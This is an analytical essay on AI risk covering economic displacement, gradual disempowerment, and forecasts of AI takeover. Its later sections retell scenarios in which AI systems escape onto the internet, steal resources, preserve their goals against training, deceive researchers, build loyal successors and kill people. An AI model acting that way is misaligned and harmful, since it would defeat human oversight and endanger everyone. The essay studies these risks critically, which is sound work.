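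Alexander thinks life is bearable today because something usually stops such races before the end: spare resources, the limits of human bodies, businesses' need to please human customers and workers, or coordination between people. For example, employers can't hire workers who never sleep. Uploads would remove that limit, and companies that sell mainly to machines would have few people to please.

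### What could stop it

People can restrain competition, and have ended profitable practices such as child labour. An inspector could save the fish farms. In the wage example, a ban on running more than 1,000 copies per original worker would keep pay at $5, five times what a copy costs. Bostrom argues that only a *singleton*, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, could reliably enforce such limits. The singleton could be a democratic world government or a superintelligence. Alexander puts his hope in a superintelligence that shares human values.

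A single coordinator could probably prevent this competition if it covered everyone and acted in time. One country that allowed unlimited copying of minds would undercut the rest, and no police ship can catch a fast colony ship that left years earlier. But a coordinator would concentrate power in a way that might be impossible to undo, so anyone who fears both a permanent ruler and unlimited competition has to decide which is worse. A narrow treaty on copying would be less dangerous than a ruler of everything, but easier to break.

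Property law could protect people without changing the competition itself. If total wages in the example rise 2,500-fold, so does income from capital, and a person who received $1,000 a year in dividends now receives $2.5 million. Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) sets out a fairly detailed plan along these lines, in which governments tax fully automated companies and pay the money out as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. An alternative from the automation engineer James Albus gives every citizen stock in trusts that own the machines. Only humans vote. Robot companies have the law, including human rights and competition rules, built into their motives, and "police clauses" require them to act together against any company that breaks it.

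Moravec points out, without seeming worried, that poorer countries could undermine the plan by attracting the same industries with lower taxes. Every country would then have a reason to cut the tax that its own people live on, which puts them in the position of the fish farmers. People who spend their dividends would also own a shrinking share of an economy in which machines reinvest everything. They could still be very comfortable, as long as the owners of nearly everything else kept respecting the claims of a group that no longer contributed anything. Property law is a good defence in the early stages, but it is doubtful that it would keep protecting them later.

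A different objection is that selection may be too slow to matter. Its speed depends on how much faster one group grows than another. If the difference in continuous growth rates is *s* a year, then the time a group takes to go from 1 per cent of the total to 99 per cent is

$$t=\frac{2\ln 99}{s}\approx\frac{9.2}{s}$$

For two human societies with growth rates a percentage point apart, that is about 920 years, which leaves plenty of time to change course. But if a machine economy doubles every year while the human-run economy grows by 3 per cent, *s* is about 0.66 and the change takes 14 years. The objection is right about competition between similar groups, but it doesn't rule out the danger from a group that grows much faster.

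Fast growth also needn't change what the winners value. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that a civilisation that wants a universe full of happy lives can expand first and make the lives happy afterwards, with little loss of speed. Any patient mind can copy a ruthless one's strategy and pursue its own goals later. This seems to me the best reply to Hanson's frontier, though it works only if minds can keep the same values through many rounds of copying and editing. The strategy doesn't help workers at subsistence, because they have nothing to save.

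### Would they be worthy heirs?

Some people think displacement would be no tragedy. Moravec told *Wired* in 1995 that robots would be "a continuation of us", according to Elon University's *Superhumanism*, and would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does. In his later book *Robot*, according to a synopsis at Blackwell's, machines learn human skills and share human goals, and people will want the machines to surpass them, as parents want their children to. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for such a handover rather than fear it.

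Insisting on human control could look like prejudice in favour of our own species if the minds that replaced us had richer lives and were far more numerous. Most of what people value about humanity is its knowledge, love, curiosity and experience, and none of these obviously requires a biological body. Every generation also gives way to one that its ancestors would find strange. A medieval peasant might be horrified by modern life, but few people think that is a reason to have prevented it.

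The comparison with children, however, leaves out that parents die of old age whatever their children do, and that good children don't starve their parents or take the ground they live on. Moravec could answer that he wanted a long and comfortable retirement for everyone. The objection would then apply to how people are displaced, not to succession itself.

A larger problem with Moravec's view is that he expects competition to produce heirs who share human values. Competition selects for the ability to copy oneself, earn and fight, and it might remove values, or consciousness, wherever they put their holders at a disadvantage. Moravec's own uploads trade away their memories and skills until hardly anything of the original person remains. Anyone who wants worthy successors therefore has a strong reason to restrain this competition.

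The people who would be replaced also haven't agreed to it. De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe people out. Usually between 40 and 60 per cent voted in favour, and these were people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

The successors would lose very little by waiting to find out more. The universe will have usable stars for billions of years, and a century is a ten-millionth of a billion years.

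## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose their say over the future even if no new kind of mind surpassed them and no machine broke a law. Elections, shareholder votes and court hearings would continue, but what people wanted would have less and less effect on what happened. Researchers call this *gradual disempowerment*.

### Nobody in charge

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is an early fictional example of this loss. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation. The Machine has no wishes of its own. A Central Committee is formally in charge, but it only announces changes that would have happened anyway. Each technician knows one small part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. People have half forgotten that humans built it, and they revere it.

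In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti dismisses her son Kuno's warning that the Machine is failing. When faults appear, people complain to the repair committee, then get used to bad music and foul bathwater. The apparatus that mends the Machine needs mending too. Finally the Machine stops and the people underground die, leaving only a few survivors on the surface.

Forster blames comfort and habit, so a few energetic people might have saved his world. His Machine also fails visibly, while a system that kept working well for purposes nobody had chosen would be harder to notice. The first half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains how such a system might arise. Machine learning is very good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly, but much less good at achieving what those measurements stand for.

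Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Halving the burglaries would cut the reports to about 300, but so would a form so tedious that half the victims gave up. A system scored only on the number of reports will use whichever method is easier. Christiano expects profit to diverge from value to customers in the same way, and laws to seem to solve problems without solving them. Investors would still own shares and try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

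At first, people could correct bad measures as they found them. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for people to design, and people would need help from machines that had also learned from measurable goals. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind. Late in the essay, military leaders give an order that their automated forces ignore. This possibility makes the process less peaceful than it sounds, because the outcome of any attempt to take back control could depend on armies that no longer consisted of people.

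### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a more general argument. Its steps are:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
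3. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that need, and weakens the deliberate methods too.
4. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. A loss of influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If all of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not be able to keep themselves alive.

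The argument depends mostly on its second step. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need them. A company that insists on having humans make decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Students will also stop training for work they expect AI to do, which will make the switch to AI more necessary.

States need taxes, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They also need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that risk, and automated surveillance could stop a revolt before it began. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking the public for much.

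A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could write the material, pass it on and make up much of the audience. One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but nobody had planned it.

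Checks and balances between the economy, the state and culture may not preserve human influence, because fixing a problem in one can create a problem in another. If wages collapse, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then rely for income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Rules to protect culture from AI would also give the state more power over what people read.

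Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have almost no influence over events. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they need. The first outcome is much better supported, because an economy can stop depending on people long before it has any use for their farmland.

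### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists have worked out the labour-market part of the argument in some detail. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They treat work as a long list of small tasks. Machines can do the simpler ones, and only people can do the rest. Once machines can do all of them, output is

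$$Y = A(K+L)$$

where *L* is the number of workers, *K* is the amount of capital in units that can each do one worker's job, and *A* is what each unit or worker produces. No employer will pay more for a worker than for a machine that does the same job, so the wage is *A*, and so is the income from a unit of capital. Labour's share of all income is

$$\frac{L}{K+L}$$

With ten units of capital per worker, labour's share of income is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If capital then grows tenfold, the share falls to about 1 per cent. The wage stays the same, while the owners of capital receive ten times as much as before.

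Wages can rise a lot before this happens. The table shows the model's results for a case with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that depend heavily on one another. The first three figures in each row are multiples of what a worker would produce without machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Capital income per worker | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
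| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 78% |
| 86% | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 53% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 14% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9% |

As long as many tasks still need people, machines make workers more valuable because the rest of production depends on them. When only a few such tasks remain, too many workers compete for them. As automation rises from 83 to 90 per cent, the wage falls by about three-quarters. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

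The table holds capital fixed, but people would build more machines, which props up wages as long as some tasks still need people. In a simulation that reaches full automation in 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation. When full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. If a long tail of tasks is hard to automate, wages can recover, as they do after about nine years in one simulation. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse because they limit how much capital is worth building.

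*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Once AI can do any job, a worker's labor is worth as much as the computing power needed to replace it. Wages stay above zero because computing power is never free, but they stop growing with the economy. Nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the computers.

His figures also suggest that this needn't happen quickly. He puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then perform 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, so computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. But if a model could do a worker's job with much less computation than a brain uses, the change would come sooner and the wage would be lower.

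Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much. This is compatible with a collapse in wages because his starting point is an economy with no computers at all, which corresponds to the table's first row. Wages in the table never fall below that level, but they can fall a long way from their peak. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the AI economy can outbid the zone for land or energy it needs.

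Later papers mostly find that wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages but shifts income towards capital if AI complements workers, and lowers wages if AI is a perfect substitute for them. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would still raise average wages, although labour's share there fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, covers the years to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34 per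 cent higher than they would be without AI. The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten those occupations too.

Labor's share of income matters more for human influence than the wage does, because a strike works by reducing output. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in his AGI economy "we would not be missed."

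### Are people like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors and lorries had replaced. *Learning more from horse employment history* tests the comparison and finds that horses benefited from new technology for centuries. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, but trade grew enough to sustain demand for horses. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach business, but people and goods still needed horses to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

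The internal combustion engine was different because it eventually did nearly everything a horse did, though this took decades. Early tractors couldn't work among growing crops, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, DeLong (2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey's figures of 26.5 million horses and mules on American farms in 1915 and about 700,000 a century later.

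*You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) objects that demand for human labour can reach zero only if no dollar anyone spends pays for human work anywhere along the supply chain. This is a good reason to doubt that all work will vanish. But demand for horses didn't reach zero either, and their numbers still collapsed once most of them earned less than they cost to keep, even though the price of hay had halved.

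Another weakness of the comparison with horses is that people can own machines and vote for subsidies. Many people would also pay extra for a human teacher or musician. The history of horses is therefore good evidence that a long record of adapting to new technology can end, but poor evidence about what happens to workers who have property and political rights.

### Would votes and shares be enough?

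Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in armies, but governments court them because they vote. Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and oil money didn't end it. Both examples suggest that people can keep formal power even when governments don't need them economically.

Neither pensioners nor Norway quite matches the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. Pensioners live among workers who are their children and expect to retire themselves. Norway still needs its people to run hospitals, collect taxes and serve in the army. If nobody's work mattered, voters would have only the law to protect them, and the officials enforcing it would rely on AI. Shareholders might fare no better. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats remained rich, which makes them a fair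 example of relative disempowerment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says they include every feedback that makes things worse and almost none that would slow the process, such as strikes, new political movements or panic. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who won limits on AI after striking in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, which makes a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

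He is right that people will resist, and resistance is probably most effective early, while strikes can still do economic damage. But the Luddites also resisted, and they lost. Differences between countries could also work against people if the countries that gave AI the most freedom became the strongest. The criticism makes gradual disempowerment seem less inevitable and less smooth, but doesn't rule it out.

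Aligned AI may be a better defence. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser as capable as any company's, it could read legislation, spot manipulation and explain how its user was losing influence. It could also negotiate easily with millions of other advisers, which might help companies and countries slow down together when none dares to do so alone. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose such AI delegates. The defence depends on who has the best AI and whom it obeys. A factory owner's loyal adviser may correctly say that replacing the workforce would be profitable, and a minister's may explain how to win elections without the workers' votes.

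One objection is that gradual disempowerment is just misalignment under another name. On this view, an economy run by AI would serve people if the systems did what people wanted, and if they didn't, the problem would be ordinary misalignment. Christiano's essay is consistent with this view, since it describes what happens if nobody solves the alignment of individual systems. Kulveit and colleagues, however, claim that people could lose influence even if every AI followed its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one.

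Even if every AI obeyed its owner perfectly, most people could still lose their influence, because the owners and officials who command the machines would no longer need them. That danger is distinct from misalignment, though it resembles an ordinary concentration of power. Humanity as a whole would lose influence only if the owners lost theirs too. Competition could force them to delegate so much that they no longer understood what they were approving. But an obedient AI would stop when its owner told it to, so the owners could still reverse course if they agreed to do it together. The thesis is therefore stronger as a warning about most people than about everyone, since a loss of influence by everyone would require either some misalignment or a failure to cooperate that even very good AI advisers couldn't fix.

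### Early signs in employment

Employment data don't yet show much of this. Korinek and colleagues report that AI has had fairly small effects on the labour market so far, even though its use has grown rapidly. They also report mixed evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI. Economy-wide figures could also hide losses in a small group, such as people looking for their first office job.

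The muted effects could be a sign of modest change or the very beginning of extreme change. The model behind the wage table gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because in that model workers do well at first and then their situation worsens quickly.

Predictions of job losses from AI go much further than the data. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers fit a milder scenario in which cognitive employment falls by 4 per cent by 2030. Both are expectations, not evidence that AI has already displaced many workers.

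### Measuring influence instead of jobs

Employment figures don't measure human influence, because a government could respond quickly to the unemployed during mass unemployment, and a country with full employment could have laws that nobody could change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws become. These measures would show how much people had delegated, but people can delegate a great deal and still keep control.

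For Chin and colleagues, getting a result that would have come anyway isn't control. That suggests asking whether outcomes change when people change their minds. For governments, a simple measure is

$$I = P(\text{passes} \mid \text{most people want it}) - P(\text{passes} \mid \text{most people oppose it})$$

If 70 per cent of popular proposals become law and 30 per cent of unpopular ones do, *I* is 0.4. If the figures later become 60 and 60, *I* is zero. People would still see most of the proposals they liked become law, and might feel well represented, even though their support made no difference to what passed.

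Persuasion could make this measure unreliable, because *I* would stay high if AI systems first convinced people to want what was about to happen. Researchers would therefore need to check whether opinion moved before or after policy. Close elections offer a cleaner test. When chance decides which of two parties narrowly wins, places governed by one party should start to differ from places governed by the other in what they spend and enforce. If those differences shrank over the years while the parties' promises stayed as far apart, voters would be losing influence.

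Companies and government offices could run similar tests on themselves. They could plant a few bad recommendations among an AI system's own and count how many the staff reject. They could also order a change that the system advises against, then check a month later whether it had happened. A practice shutdown would show whether an office could still do its work without AI, and how long it would take to recover.

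## Forecasts written as stories and as probabilities

Tests like these could detect a loss of influence as it happens. Forecasters try to predict whether people will lose control, how, and by when. Some describe one possible course of events in detail, while others estimate the probability of a whole class of outcomes.

### Three takeovers, step by step

Gwern (2022), a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning, tried in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* to imagine a sudden AI takeover with only the kinds of neural network that already existed. The story takes place after an earlier AI incident. According to the summary in *Clippy²*, an alliance has since adopted rules to prevent another, but competition keeps driving research on.

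A researcher at a large technology company starts an automated search for better learning algorithms and leaves it running. One of the resulting models has read a lot of the internet, including writing about Clippy, an AI that maximises paperclips. The model considers whether it might be such an agent, and works out that by acting like one it would gain an enormous reward if the guess were right and lose little if it were wrong. It breaks out onto the internet, copies itself widely, steals money and computing power, and keeps people busy with other crises until they can't stop it. The researcher could have switched off the run at the start, but nobody was monitoring it.

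The plot depends on a very large jump in ability during one unattended run. With more gradual progress, people would have had more than one earlier incident to learn from.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about a model called Sable. Its makers run it overnight on a huge number of processors to attack famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable reasons in a form that they can't read. It realises that further training could remove some of its goals, so it steers its own thinking to preserve them. After the company puts it to work for customers, a copy gets out, makes money and manipulates people who don't know whom they are helping. It later releases a disease. The survivors are short of workers and desperate for cures, so they give AI more and more computing power, and eventually Sable doesn't need them.

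People never object to Sable because they never learn of anything to object to. For that to happen, Sable must already have lasting goals on its first night, and every later check must miss them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and don't expect events to follow it.

*AI 2027* gives governments and companies a much larger role. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues. In it, the American company OpenBrain builds a series of models to speed up AI research. China steals one early in 2027, after which any delay looks dangerous. By the autumn, a model called Agent-4 is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Researchers find signs that it has been deceiving them, somebody leaks the news, and a small committee of company and government officials has to decide whether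 to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. Officials come to rely on the successor's advice, even about whether to trust it. The successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that looks like a peace treaty, and both countries quickly build robot factories. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the AI waits until then because it must first automate enough of the economy to survive without people. It later keeps some engineered human-like creatures that approve of everything it does, much like the improved substitutes that Soares doesn't count as human survival.

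In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms its deception and shuts the model down. OpenBrain then builds new models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives within about a year, but it obeys the committee. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so even the hopeful ending leaves most people without a say. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending, starting from roughly the same premises.

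The committee's vote is the last point at which people could stop the AI by ordinary means. The story reaches that point only if automated research keeps accelerating, training gives Agent-4 goals of its own, and fear of China outweighs evidence of deception.

### Marking *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions, so readers can check them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* had predicted that models would solve 85 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best model solved 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas the leading American companies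 were within about two months of each other.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so this stage would start in late 2027 and end around May 2029 instead of December 2027.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The largest error it found was in the prediction of how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by one survey. The scenario had also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which hadn't happened. In April, an independent scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Most of the others were just starting to come true, and nine were not yet testable.

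This is a good record for such a specific forecast, but some of the correct predictions were easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that one of their descriptions of AI training was already true when they published it. The predictions whose dates have passed mostly concern speed and business. They don't test whether a model like Agent-4 would have the dangerous goals that make the story a dystopia.

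The forecasters' expectations have moved later and then earlier. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event had a 50 per cent chance of happening, were later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

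The main reason for the last change was a report published five days earlier by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI, which gives a speed-up from AI of roughly

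$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4 per cent. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The forecasters were right to change their minds, but their dates are not very firm if one measurement can move them by several years.

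### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension, because it includes the suspension. But the forecasters gave the combination an average probability of about 0.47 per cent, against 0.14 per cent for the suspension. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

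The same applies to takeover stories. The chances of their steps multiply, as they did for the premises about indifferent machines, so a story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Cutting a detail such as the Chinese theft would make *AI 2027* more probable, but most readers would probably find it less convincing.

A takeover could still be likely, because many other stories could end the same way. Fifty separate routes with a half per cent chance each would add up to 25 per cent. Showing that Sable's plan is improbable is therefore weak evidence about the total, unless most of the other routes share the same flaw. Depending on a sudden jump in ability would be such a flaw, but *AI 2027* describes a takeover that needs only a fairly gradual increase.

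Detail is more useful for testing plans. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the *AI 2027* team's follow-up, describes a future in which the United States and China verify each other's restraint and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team now recommends such a deal. Lawfare calls this method "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out how a proposal would work in practice. Having to specify what each government does next exposes gaps that a list of recommendations can hide. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because whoever writes the plan also decides how everyone in the story behaves.

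### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered what might happen by 2070 and gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The AI systems he considered are highly capable, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
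| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
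| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore estimated the probability at about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10 per cent.

Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points would make the result 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would make it just under 2 per cent. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a claim is 40 or 50 per cent, so the calculation can't distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 12 per cent one.

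Multiplying premises can also give a result that is much too low, because it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose somebody thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Three things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and each has a 10 per cent chance if control is easy and a 90 per cent chance if it is hard. Each has a 50 per cent chance on average, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent. But the correct answer is

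$$\frac{0.9^3 + 0.1^3}{2} \approx 36.5\%$$

The first failure is evidence that control is hard, so it raises the chance of the second to 82 per cent. If both happen, the chance of the third is 89 per cent. Carlsmith tried to allow for this effect, but someone reading down a list may overlook it.

Listing either the things that must go right or the things that must go wrong can also skew a forecast. Soares argued in 2022 that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Someone who listed six of them, gave each a 65 per cent chance and multiplied the probabilities would put humanity's chance of survival below 8 per cent. The same calculation for six things that had to go wrong would put the chance of disaster below 8 per cent.

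Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to such figures generally. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, think people should examine how a catastrophe could actually happen and the assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about it. That is a fair criticism of a number given without an argument, but it is less persuasive against Carlsmith, because critics can see exactly which of his premises they disagree with.

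### What surveys have found

Recent surveys of experts have often asked about the speed of AI progress or attitudes to risk rather than the probability of extinction. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of 339 experts, who on average gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days and outperforms any human software engineer. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published the same year, found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the main argument for doom. Many of the people who reject that argument may therefore never have heard of this step.

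The older surveys did ask for the probability of disaster:

| Survey | People asked | Question | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 5% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
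| The same tournament | 89 superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Their estimate was about an eighth of the AI experts', even though the two groups spent months exchanging arguments.

Small differences in wording also change the estimates. In both AI Impacts surveys, the median rose to 10 per cent when the question specifically mentioned people failing to control AI. A narrower event shouldn't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so this looks like the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found. The rise also suggests that many researchers don't have a settled number in mind.

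The median superforecaster in the tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the median AI expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, but the superforecasters' larger error is a reason to doubt their view of the speed of AI progress. The organisers found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

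Most of the estimates that made news in 2026 came from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He knows the systems far better than most survey respondents. But people who worry about AI are more likely to take such a job and to publish a number, so his estimate isn't a reliable guide to what researchers in general think.

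### The old dates

In 1965, Good thought that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was at least 25 years too early. Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years also looks too early, though his wider range, 2005 to 2030, does not end for another four years.

Until recently, many researchers thought 2030 was much too soon, but METR's measurements now make it look reasonable. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length had grown from around an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours. If it kept doubling at that rate for another four years, it would exceed a century of one person's working time. The trend may well not last that long, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.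 Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which current models do not.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

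Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that measurements like METR's exaggerate what AI can do in real work, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the only company covered by METR's report on accelerating research. Naam and METR could both be right if the companies differ or if AI speeds up research before it can handle whole projects alone.

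On this evidence, Good's date was wrong and Vinge's might be right, but neither man's reasoning predicted the date. Good's argument would apply equally well in any century, and Vinge relied mainly on the growth of computing power, which METR is confident did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

### Two views from one week in November 2026

80,000 Hours published *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a lecture that Christiano (2026) gave in Toronto on 9 November 2026. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person fighting the American military. He thinks many people would probably die.

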